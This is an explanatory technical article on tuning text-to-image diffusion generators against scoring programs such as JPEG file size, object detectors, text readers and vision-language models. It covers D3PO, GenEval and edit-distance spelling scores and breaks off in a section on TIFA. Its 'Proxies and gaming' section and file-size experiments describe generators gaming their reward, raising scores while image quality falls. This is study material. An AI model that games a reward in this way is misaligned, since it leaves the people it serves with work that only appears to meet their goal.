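# Aligning image generators with black-box feedback functions instead of a trained reward model

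## What it means to align an image generator without training a reward model

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on a large collection of captioned images. Its pictures then resemble those images, but they may not show what the user asked for. For the prompt "a sign that says OPEN", a generator can return a convincing shop door with a sign that reads OPNE. Aligning the generator means adjusting it so that its pictures more often have a desired property, in this case correct spelling.

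One well-established way of doing this comes from work on language models. Developers collect human judgements of generated images, fit a *reward model* that predicts those judgements, and then tune the generator to raise the predictions. The alternative skips the fitting step and tunes the generator directly against a *feedback function*, which is any procedure that takes an image x and its prompt c and returns a score r(x, c). Software that reads the lettering on the sign and compares it with the word OPEN is a feedback function.

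### From noise to an image

A diffusion model begins with an array of random numbers, $x_T$, and cleans it up over $T$ denoising steps. At each step the network takes the current noisy array $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and predicts what a slightly cleaner array should look like on average, $\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network step by step, then draws the next array from a normal distribution around that prediction:

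$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ sets how much new randomness is added at step $t$. The last array, $x_0$, is the picture. Because the starting noise and the steps are both random, the same prompt gives a different sign every time, and some read OPNE instead of OPEN.

Most recent generators use flow matching instead. In training, developers blend a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$, at every point of the blend (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards to $t = 0$ in small steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in much of this research, takes 40 steps by default. The sampler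 adds no randomness after the first draw of noise, which complicates training methods that depend on trying out variations.

Neither kind of training contains a term for correct spelling. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that most people who use these models have no interest in how well they match a data distribution, and wrote down the goal that they do have:

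$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\ x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\, r(x_0, c) \,\big]$$

J is the average score over many pictures that the generator with weights $\theta$ makes from prompts in a set the developer chooses. The aim is to maximize J. Suppose the only prompt is the OPEN sign, and r returns 1 when the sign reads OPEN and 0 otherwise. Then J is the share of signs spelled correctly, and a generator that gets six in ten right has J = 0.6. One lucky picture has little effect on J. Flaws that r doesn't check have no effect, so a sign with perfect letters on a melted door still scores 1.

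### Where the score comes from

The formula is silent about the origin of r, and this is where the approaches part.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, give an early example of a reward model fitted for the purpose. They wrote 2,700 prompts that asked for particular counts, colours and backgrounds ("two green dogs in a city"), and had Stable Diffusion v1.5 generate about 27,000 images from them. Human labellers looked at three images at a time and marked each one good or bad. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a small network on top of CLIP, an existing model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. Its loss has two parts:

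$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - r_\phi(x, c))^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}^{\text{pc}}(\phi)$$

The first part of the reward model's loss is the squared gap between its prediction and the human mark y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The second part, weighted by λ, uses altered prompts. For each image marked good, a script writes variants of its prompt, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" where the original had "red dog". A softmax turns the reward model's scores for the original and the variants into probabilities, and the loss grows as the original's probability shrinks. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on its own images, weighting each image's log-likelihood by its predicted reward and adding a term on ordinary training images to keep the pictures natural. On half of the test queries, at least seven of nine raters preferred the tuned model for its match to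 the prompt. Image fidelity fell slightly, and it fell considerably more when they tuned naively.

With a reward model, labellers mark pictures of the OPEN sign that read OPNE as bad, and the model has to infer spelling from the marks, even though a program could check it directly. More data helps with other properties. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million pairwise votes on images from more than 100 generators. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people choose image A over image B to a logistic function of the difference between their scores. They still found the reward model largely insensitive to things that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present, and they added checklists.

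A second family of methods trains no separate reward model but still needs comparisons. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, introduced D3PO, which adapts a method for language models called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its starting point is a fact about the ideal tuned generator. If a generator maximises value while paying a cost β for each unit of divergence from its original version, then its best policy raises the probability of a denoising step, relative to the original, exponentially in that step's value. Turned round, the value of a step can be read off as β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability. Yang and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model drops out:

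$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \rho\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid s^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid s^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid s^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid s^l)}\right)\right]$$

Here ρ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its reference version. $a^w$ is a denoising step that led to the image a person chose, $a^l$ is a step that led to the one they rejected, and $s$ is the state (prompt, step number, noisy array) from which each step started. If a person prefers a sign that reads OPEN to one that reads OPNE, the loss makes the steps that led to OPEN more probable and the steps that led to OPNE less probable. Handling whole chains of steps at once would have taken more than 100 GB of graphics memory, so D3PO works step by step and assumes that every step towards the preferred image was the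 better one. This assumption is crude, because a step that settled the colour of the door gets the same credit as the one that settled the spelling.

D3PO does not save much human labour. Its prompt-matching experiment ran for ten rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and two images per prompt, so its 16 evaluators made 40,000 comparisons in total. In the final test, people preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time and the untuned model's 14.7%, with two other tuning methods sharing the rest. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), dropping the reward model removes the risk of specifying it wrongly, but a fitted reward model can score new prompts and serve several rounds of tuning, whereas direct tuning needs preference data each time.

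Text Preference Optimization gets its comparisons without asking anyone. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, keep the image fixed and compare prompts. They take a captioned image, have a language model rewrite the caption so that it no longer fits ("three trees" becomes "five trees"), and train the generator to prefer the matched caption $c^w$ to the mismatched one $c^l$:

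$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c^w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c^l)}\right)\right]$$

The generator should learn to assign a photograph of an OPEN sign a higher probability under the caption "a sign that says OPEN" than under "a sign that says CLOSED". A related loss, TKTO, treats each caption separately as a match or a mismatch. No human compares images, but the method does need a dataset of accurately captioned pictures. Xian and colleagues used one with a million.

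The evidence is encouraging but rather narrow. All of it comes from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an old model, and the main comparisons are scored by learned preference predictors. On one prompt set, PickScore, a widely used predictor, rated the TDPO model's images above the original model's 83% of the time, but plain fine-tuning on the same captioned images reached 76%. Results are mixed against models trained on real human choices. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, TKTO's win rate according to another predictor, HPS, was 71%, compared with 84% for its human-trained counterpart.

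The remaining option is to use a feedback function without changing it. Liu and colleagues did this with almost exactly the OPEN example. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts of the form 'A sign that says "text"'. A text reader transcribed each generated sign, and a short formula scored the transcription by the number of single-character edits needed to match the target, so nobody had to label images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's spelling accuracy, measured by the same formula, rose from 59% to 92% on separate test prompts.

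The preferences used in a preference loss can come from a feedback function as well as from people. Yang and colleagues also ran D3PO without human raters, treating the image with the smaller file size, or the higher score from an aesthetics predictor, as the preferred one. It did nearly as well as methods that used the scores themselves.

### How much learning a feedback function contains

Developers who align an image generator this way don't train a reward model, but their scorer can still have a learned component, and in most published work it does. Feedback functions fall into four grades by how much of the score comes from a trained network.

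| Grade | What somebody trained | What the score measures for "a sign that says OPEN" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure computation | Nothing | The picture's file size, for example; the spelling hardly enters |
| Rule on a detector's or text reader's output | The detector or reader | The distance between the transcribed letters and OPEN |
| Frozen vision-language model | The whole scorer, on general image and text data | The model's answer to "Does the sign say OPEN?" |
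| Frozen preference predictor | The whole scorer, on human verdicts about images | How much people would probably like the picture for this prompt |

File size is the standard example of purely computed feedback. Black and colleagues chose it because captions rarely mention it, so users can't get it by prompting. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) still uses it as a stand-in for scientific objectives that software can measure but that can't be differentiated. The score is exact, but it is of little use to someone who wants an image of a sign.

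Papers use different terms for rewards that apply a rule to the output of a detector or text reader. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) divides rewards into "verifiable" ones, including object checks and text reading, and "model-based" ones such as PickScore. *Lance* (2026) uses the text reader PaddleOCR as "the reward model" in training on 20,000 prompts. Both labels are slightly misleading. Anyone can check the rule by recounting the edits between OPNE and OPEN, but the transcription comes from a neural network that can misread a sign. PaddleOCR is a model that supplies a reward, but nobody fitted it to human opinions of images.

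When a frozen vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, provides the feedback, the scoring rule is implicit in the network's weights. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the VLM a generated picture and measures the probability the VLM assigns to the words of the original prompt. The method involves "no annotation and no reward model training" of its own. Its scorer, Qwen3-VL-32B, has 32 billion parameters, and any errors it makes in interpreting pictures carry over directly into the score.

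A frozen preference predictor is a reward model that somebody else trained. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward were trained on large collections of human comparisons, and the LAION aesthetics predictor on 176,000 human ratings. Black and colleagues made the same point about their own experiment with the LAION predictor, which they classed as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A team that downloads PickScore avoids collecting labels and training a model, but it inherits the errors in the original labels and has less chance of correcting them than Lee and colleagues had with their own labels. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) criticizes such predictors for combining several kinds of preference into one opaque number, which makes them hard to interpret and open to exploitation.

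Some systems don't fit neatly into any of the grades. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate reward model to imitate scores such as object counts rather than human judgements. It uses the surrogate because its fast generators produce blurry images under the standard score-only methods. *CANDOR* (2026) trains without an external scorer, using only an intrinsic, self-denoising signal as its reward.

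### Black-box and differentiable scores

Scorers also differ in what information a developer can get from them, regardless of how much of the scorer is learned. A score is *differentiable* if a developer can calculate how it would change with a small change to each pixel. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains that the developer can then backpropagate the gradient from the finished image through the sampler's steps to the generator's weights, and adjust the weights to raise the score. A score is *black-box* if the developer can only submit an image and receive a number.

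The spelling score for the OPEN sign is black-box because it counts edits, so it changes in whole steps and gives no useful gradient. Darkening a malformed letter pixel by pixel doesn't change the score until the reader transcribes it as a different letter, at which point the score jumps. Luo and colleagues give object counts and people's yes-or-no verdicts as other examples, and argue that methods that require gradients can't use most of the signals that matter in practice.

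This distinction does not line up with the four grades of feedback function. JPEG file size involves no learning and gives no usable gradient. PickScore is a neural network and could supply one, but the Flow-GRPO experiments used only its scores. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the older tuning methods of each kind. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp send gradients back from the reward, while DDPO (Black and colleagues) and DPOK use policy gradients, which make high-scoring samples more likely using only the scorer's output. A black-box method accepts any grade of feedback function, but it gets one number per image instead of a gradient showing how to change each pixel.

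### Proxies and gaming

The person who typed "a sign that says OPEN" wanted a believable picture of a sign with that word on it, but the text reader's score measures only the word. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what is actually wanted. The other feedback functions mentioned above are also proxies, except for file size when small files are the actual goal.

A proxy can work well for sorting existing pictures and then fail once a generator trains against it, because training pushes the generator towards whatever scores well, including images that aren't what was wanted. *Gaming the score*, which the literature mostly calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly those terms, as optimisation of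 an imperfect proxy that degrades performance on the true objective. For example, a generator that answered every request for a sign with flat block capitals on a blank background would be gaming a spelling score, even if the text reader read every word correctly.

That last case affects how much one can gain by not training a reward model. Skipping that training removes one source of error, the difference between people's judgements and what a model learned from them, but the score can still differ from what people want. Hong and colleagues found gaming whether the score came from a preference predictor, an object detector or a fine-tuned multimodal scorer. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator against their own reward model, and again against PickScore, the score kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall, so the decline could not be detected from the score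 alone.

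## Scores a program can compute: file size, object counts, positions and rendered text

How far a score can differ from what someone wants depends on what the program computes. File size is the simplest case, because a JPEG encoder with fixed settings always produces the same number of bytes for the same picture. To score object counts, positions or rendered text, the program first needs a neural network to find the objects or read the letters. Both the network and the rule that turns its output into a score can introduce errors.

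### File size

Black and colleagues picked file size because captions rarely mention it, so adding "30 kilobytes" to a prompt gives the generator nothing to go on. They fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels, which meant that a file could shrink only if the picture itself became easier to compress. If $S(x)$ is the size in kilobytes of image x after JPEG compression, the scores for their two tasks, small files and large files, are

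$$r_{\text{small}}(x, c) = -S(x), \qquad r_{\text{large}}(x, c) = S(x)$$

Suppose a picture of a lion in long grass takes up 100 kB and one of a lion on bare sand takes up 40 kB. On the small-file task they score −100 and −40, so the picture with bare sand scores higher.

This is because of how JPEG compresses images. An uncompressed picture of this size takes 786,432 bytes, three per pixel. The encoder divides it into 4,096 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as an average plus a set of increasingly fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of those patterns. In a block of clear sky, almost all the strengths round to zero, and zeros take up hardly any space, while a block of grass or fur keeps many nonzero strengths and so takes up more.

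Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts that named 398 kinds of animal. On the small-file task, the tuned generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed the rest. On the large-file task, it added fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly. The scoring formula has no term for backgrounds or edges, so the generator learned both strategies from the scores alone.

The animals stayed recognisable, but not because of the score. $S(x)$ does not depend on the prompt c, so a plain grey square would score higher than any picture of a lion. Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each generator and took their example pictures from the last one before it began to deteriorate. When they continued the run that rewarded large files, the generator ended up producing noise.

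They also rescaled the scores separately for each prompt, to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A zebra's stripes compress badly whatever the background, but after rescaling, a zebra picture is compared only with other zebra pictures. Rescaling also gives the same result whether the program measures file size in bytes or kilobytes.

Each call to the scoring function takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Speed matters because tuning requires many calls. Black and colleagues ran their methods to 50,000 images, and they plotted progress against the number of scored images because scoring becomes the bottleneck in many applications. A scorer that took a tenth of a second per image would add 83 minutes to such a run if it scored images one at a time.

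File size is still used as a test case. *Reward Interface*, from the documentation of the current training library verl-omni, lists JPEG compressibility among the built-in scorers, with code adapted from the original experiment. The interface treats a scorer as a black box. The scorer receives the picture as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, along with a reference answer that the file-size scorer doesn't need, and returns a number.

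### How GenEval checks a picture

To score an image for the prompt "four giraffes", a program has to detect what is in the picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) proposed doing this with existing object detectors. The usual automatic measures at the time gave only an overall number. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how similar an image and a text are. A poor score on either doesn't show whether a giraffe is missing or a car is the wrong colour.

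GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories, which *RAISE* (2026) lists as single object, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding. Attribute binding prompts specify a colour for each object. No single prompt tests everything, but an invented one, "two giraffes to the left of a red car", can show all the steps.

1. An object detector goes over the image. For each object it finds, it returns a label such as "giraffe", a confidence between 0 and 1, and the object's location.
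2. The program throws out detections with low confidence, counts the rest under each label, and compares the counts with the prompt: two giraffes and one car.
3. For the colour, the program cuts the car out of the picture and gives the cut-out to CLIP with a list of colour names. The name that fits best is the car's colour.
4. For the position, the program compares the boxes around the objects. If a giraffe's box has its centre 120 pixels from the left edge and the car's centre is at 370, the giraffe is to the left. The rule needs a margin, so that two objects almost on top of each other count as neither left nor right.
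5. The image passes if it passes every check that its prompt calls for.

Simple rules count the objects and compare their boxes, while neural networks supply the labels, boxes and colour names. *reward-server*, the scoring software for Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO training method, uses the Mask2Former detector for objects and CLIP for colours. *ReNO* (2024) describes an evaluation with MaskFormer, a related detector, and averages the results over four random seeds because a generator can get a prompt right once by luck.

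Calling the scorer takes far more computing resources than compressing a file. The recommended set-up for *reward-server* runs the scorer on eight graphics processors alongside the training job, using about 10 GB of memory on each. Because the scorer needs older library versions, it has its own software environment and runs as a separate server, and the training program sends pictures to it.

Ghosh reports strong agreement between this kind of check and human judgement. This is good evidence that the check can rank generators that nobody has tuned against the detector. The evidence is weaker for using the check to tune a generator, because the tuned generator will produce pictures that were not in the comparison.

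Some errors are easy to predict. The detector behind *reward-server* was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. These include giraffes but not capybaras, so the detector can't score a prompt about capybaras. Detectors also miss objects that are partly hidden behind others, as giraffes in a herd often are.

The count also depends on the detector's confidence cut-off. If the detector finds four giraffes with confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, a cut-off of 0.8 leaves three and a cut-off of 0.7 leaves four. The same picture can therefore fail or pass because of a setting unrelated to the prompt. A generator can improve its count by drawing a missing fourth giraffe or by making a faint one look more like a typical giraffe, and the program can't distinguish the two.

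A correct count is also little evidence that the objects are well formed. In *Bridging the Gap*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared several tuned generators on prompts for one to four sheep. The generators produced the right number, but in one picture of four sheep, one had no head. A detector can label a headless sheep as a sheep with high confidence because it still has wool and legs.

The position check compares two-dimensional boxes, so it can test "left of" and "above" but not "behind" or "inside". It also passes an image for "a cup to the right of a laptop" if the cup is floating in mid-air beside the laptop. The colour check returns one colour name for the whole object, so it works better for a red car than for a red car with a white roof.

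### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score works for a benchmark but is a poor signal for tuning, particularly early on. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the generator makes pictures with one, two, three and six, they all score 0, and a method that learns from differences between scores has nothing to learn from. Easy prompts also give no signal, because every picture passes. For example, *RAISE*, a method that refines pictures by search, passes all of GenEval's two-object prompts and 98% of its colour prompts.

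Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for counting by using the relative error:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

$N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds in the generated picture, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Because the error is relative, one missing giraffe lowers the score by 0.5 when the prompt specifies two and by 0.1 when it specifies ten.

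Niu and colleagues instead divided the smaller of the two numbers by the larger, as one part of a bigger formula. The two rules give the same score for up to four giraffes and different scores above four.

| Giraffes detected (four requested) | Pass or fail | Relative error | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
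| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |

The score based on relative error has no lower limit. Eight giraffes score the same as none, and nine score lower. A developer who wants scores between 0 and 1 can clip negative values to 0, but then nine and twelve giraffes score the same, and the generator is not rewarded for moving from twelve to nine. The ratio avoids this problem, though it penalizes extra objects rather lightly. Which score is better depends on the generator's usual mistake, and the choice hardly matters if it tends to draw too few objects.

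Liu and colleagues give partial credit for colour and position. A picture earns part of the score when it has the right number of objects, and the rest only when the colour or position is also right. For the prompt "a red car and a blue bench", a picture with one red car and one green bench fails GenEval, but it is closer to the prompt than a picture with no bench and scores higher under this rule.

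The test output in the instructions for *reward-server* shows the difference between a partial score and a pass-or-fail result. For one colour-attribution image, the server returns a score of 0.75, but both of its pass-or-fail results, a plain reward and a strict one, are 0. Four equally weighted checks (whether each of the two objects is present and whether each has the right colour) would give 0.75 if one failed. GenEval results are pass rates, so a developer who reports the average partial score will get a higher number that can't be compared with other GenEval results.

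### Objects and numbers in one formula

The CQ score from Niu and colleagues measures both whether the right objects are present and whether there are the right number of each. A small language program first reduces the prompt to a list of object names and number words, turning plurals into singulars and assuming one of anything without a number. From "four cats and two dogs resting on a sunny porch", the program drops "resting" and "sunny", so they can't affect the score.

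Next, the YOLOS detector draws boxes around the objects it detects in the picture. The program discards boxes with a confidence below 0.8. When two boxes share more than half of the area they cover together, it keeps only the one with the higher confidence, on the assumption that both mark the same object. It can therefore count two giraffes standing close together as one.

Let K be the number of classes (kinds of object) that the detector finds and M the number in the prompt. For detected class i, $n_i$ is the count and $\bar p_i$ the average confidence. For requested class j, $m_j$ is the number in the prompt. The category part and the quantity part are

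$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \bar p_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{class } i \text{ is in the prompt}], \qquad Q = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\min(n_i, m_j)}{\max(n_i, m_j)}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean, $2AQ/(A+Q)$, which is low if either part is low.

Niu and colleagues illustrate the notation with a prompt that asks for four people and one pair of skis, and a picture that shows exactly that. The confidences for the people add up to 3.921, an average of 0.980, and the confidence for the skis is 0.903, so A = 0.942. For Q, the double sum compares every detected class with every requested class. The two matching comparisons, people with people and skis with skis, each give 1, and the two comparisons between people and skis each give 1/4. The average is Q = 0.625, and the final score is 0.75, even though the picture is correct.

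Worse, Q doesn't depend on which object has which number. One person with four pairs of skis also gives 0.625, and so do four of each. If the skis are missing altogether, K falls to 1, Q stays at 0.625 and A rises to 0.980, so the formula as printed gives 0.76, slightly more than it gives the correct picture. If the program compared each class only with its own number in the prompt, the correct picture would score 0.97. The code behind the experiments may well do that, but the example shows why it is worth checking a formula by hand on a few pictures before trusting it.

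The reported results are modest. After Niu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, its average CQ score rose from 0.337 to 0.383. FID, for which lower is better, fell from 18.75 to 18.38, so image quality didn't suffer by that measure. On prompts that asked for random numbers of objects from a growing number of classes, the tuned generator scored only 0.162. Part of that drop may come from the formula, because each added class brings more comparisons between unrelated numbers.

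In this experiment, Niu and colleagues sent gradients back through the detector to the generator, so they did not treat the scorer as a black box. A count has no useful gradient, so the gradient has to come from the detector's confidences. It can raise the detector's confidence in a sheep, but it doesn't directly push the generator to add another one. A method that uses only the final number can reward an extra sheep whenever one happens to appear.

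### Rendered text

For signs, Liu and colleagues used a rule much like the one for counting, with a floor at zero:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

$N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested text. $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the text reader's transcription into the requested text. If the requested text is OPEN, a transcription of OPEN scores 1. OPFN needs one substitution and scores 0.75. OFN needs a substitution and an insertion, so it scores 0.5. SALE needs four edits and scores 0.

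Edit distance doesn't always match a person's sense of how bad a mistake is. If the target is OPEN, OPNE has all the right letters but scores only 0.5, because swapping two letters counts as two edits. OPFN has a wrong letter and scores 0.75. One wrong letter lowers the score by a quarter of a point in OPEN but only a seventeenth in GRAND OPENING TODAY (without the spaces), so the pressure to fix the last mistake is weaker in long texts.

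The formula alone can score a correct image too low if the image contains other text. A sign that reads OPEN DAILY is five letters away from OPEN, so it scores 0 even though it includes the requested word. One open implementation, which pairs the text reader PaddleOCR with an edit-distance library, removes spaces and converts both texts to lower case, then gives a score of 1 if the requested text appears anywhere in the transcription.

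The extra rule fixes the score for OPEN DAILY but creates new problems. GRAND REOPENING also scores 1, because it contains the letters of OPEN in order. OPFN DAILY scores 0, because the extra letters count again when the requested word has a mistake. A single wrong letter therefore lowers the score by 0.25 when the word appears alone, but by a full point when DAILY follows it. The program checks only the first quoted text in the prompt, so if the prompt asks for "OPEN" on the sign and "PUSH" on the door, it never checks for PUSH. It also ignores case, so oPeN scores the same as OPEN.

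None of this involves a neural network, and a developer can find and fix such problems by testing the rule on a list of strings. The text reader is harder to check. It may fail on ornate lettering that people read easily, which pushes the generator towards plain type, or it may transcribe a malformed letter as the correct one. It also doesn't identify which object the text is on, so the word OPEN across the sky above the shop scores as well as OPEN on the sign.

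Running a text reader takes longer than compressing a file, but PaddleOCR is small enough to run without a graphics processor. Some developers accept more computation in exchange for a stronger reader. ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026) sends the picture to a vision-language model and applies edit distance to the transcription. Such a model should read unusual lettering better. But because it has also learned which words are likely on a shop door, it may read OPNE as OPEN and miss the kind of spelling error the score is meant to catch.

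### Properties of a batch

All the scores so far are computed from one picture at a time, but some properties exist only for a set of pictures. If someone asks for "a photo of a doctor" eight times and gets eight men, each picture may be fine, but no r(x, c) computed from a single picture can measure the imbalance.

A program can score the whole batch instead. A classifier sorts the pictures into G groups, and the score measures how far the shares $\hat q_g$ are from the shares the developer wants. With equal shares as the target, often called statistical parity, one simple version is

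$$r(x_1, \dots, x_B) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|\hat q_g - \frac{1}{G}\right|$$

Six men and two women give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of −0.25. A perfect balance gives 0.

All eight pictures get the same score of −0.25, although two of them helped. One way to fix this is to recompute the batch score without each picture in turn. Without one of the pictures of men, the batch scores −0.214, so that picture lowered the score by 0.036. Without one of the pictures of women, it scores −0.357, so that picture raised the score by 0.107. These differences give the generator a separate score for each picture.

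Batch scores are also noisy when batches are small. Even a perfectly balanced generator draws each picture independently, so it will produce four men and four women in only 27% of batches of eight and lose points on the rest by chance. Larger batches reduce the noise but require more pictures per score. The classifier is the more serious limitation, because it assigns people to groups by their appearance and its mistakes become part of the target. A developer also has to choose the groups and their shares, which no program can decide.

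### Code that draws a picture

Some generators write a program that draws the picture. Vector graphics are the usual example: the file contains instructions such as "a black circle of radius 20 at this point", and software called a renderer turns them into pixels. If there is a target picture, the score can simply compare the two. With pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and R(x) as the rendered version of code x,

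$$r(x, T) = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(R(x)_p - T_p\big)^2$$

where T is the target and P the number of pixels. The calculation has no learned part. It is black-box for a simple reason: the code consists of characters, and there is no such thing as changing a character slightly.

Pixel comparison can mislead badly on simple drawings. Suppose the target is a black icon that covers 5% of a white page. An empty page differs from it on 5% of the pixels and scores 0.95. An icon with exactly the right shape that doesn't overlap the target differs on 10% and scores 0.90, so the generator scores higher by drawing nothing. A developer can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the dark pixels, or by comparing the pictures with a neural network that responds to shapes, though a score that relies on the network is no longer purely computed.

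The score also needs a target picture, so it suits tasks such as turning a scanned logo into vector code. A text prompt such as "draw me a friendly owl" doesn't provide one, although a renderer can still check that the code runs.

| Property | Score | Learned part | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Minus the JPEG size, or plus for large files | None | Everything else in the picture, and the whole prompt |
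| Number of objects | 1 minus the relative error in the count | Object detector | Deformed objects; kinds of object the detector doesn't know; objects partly hidden by others |
| Colour | Part of the credit for the right count, the rest for the right colour | Detector and CLIP | Objects with several colours |
| Position | Part of the credit for the right count, the rest for the right position | Detector | Depth, contact and support |
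| Objects and numbers together | CQ score (Niu and colleagues) | Detector and prompt parser | As printed, missing objects and swapped numbers |
| Rendered text | 1 minus edits per requested character, at least 0 | Text reader or vision-language model | Typeface, and whether the text is on the right object |
| Balance across a batch | Minus the distance from the target shares | Classifier | Quality of each picture; groups the classifier doesn't distinguish |
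| Rendered code | 1 minus the mean squared pixel difference | None | Right shapes in the wrong place; anything without a target picture |

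## Scores from frozen vision-language models and preference predictors

A detector trained on COCO can find the bicycle in a picture of "a dolphin riding a bike", but it has no label for dolphins, and no rule about bounding boxes can determine whether the animal is riding. A vision-language model (VLM) can handle both because its training covered far more kinds of things. A VLM outputs text, but a tuning method needs a number, which developers get in four main ways.

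### Comparing a caption with the prompt

The dolphin comes from an experiment by Black and colleagues. Each of their prompts named one of 45 common animals and one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. They showed every generated picture to LLaVA, an open VLM, and asked "what is happening in this image?" They then compared the answer with the prompt using BERTScore, which represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. The recall version of BERTScore finds, for every word in the prompt, the most similar word in the caption, and averages the similarities:

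$$r(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\ \max_{j \in d(x)} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here d(x) is LLaVA's caption and $e_i$ is the list of numbers for word i. If the caption is "a dolphin swimming in the sea", the prompt word "dolphin" has a close match, but "riding" and "bike" have only distant ones, so the score drops. Extra details in the caption don't lower the score, because the sum runs over the words of the prompt.

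Tuning against this score seemed to work, judging by the images. The original generator never produced a dolphin on a bike, so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. Black and colleagues credit the other prompts for the improvement. The tuned generator also did better on activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam. The average score showed the change less clearly, since a small difference in BERTScore can mean a large difference in relevance.

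Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the score did not explicitly reward that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Most pictures of animals doing chores in the generator's original training data may be cartoons, or LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, in which case a weakness in the frozen scorer changed the generator's style.

A more basic problem is that LLaVA writes its caption without seeing the prompt, so it can leave out the detail that matters. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this weakens the score in *TIFA*. They took 160 prompts and one image per prompt from each of five generators, 800 images in all. Two people rated how well each image matched the text from 1 to 5, with instructions to disregard image quality. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0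 is chance). Hu and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the average ratings and several automatic scores, which is 1 if a score ranks the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Caption comparison reached 0.34 at best, about the same as CLIPScore's 0.33. It used BLIP-2 captions and older measures of text similarity, so this is only indirect evidence about LLaVA with BERTScore.

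### Asking about one detail at a time

TIFA asks the VLM specific questions instead. For "a photo of three dogs", it works as follows.

1. A language model, GPT-3 in the original version, lists the elements of the prompt: photo, three, dogs.
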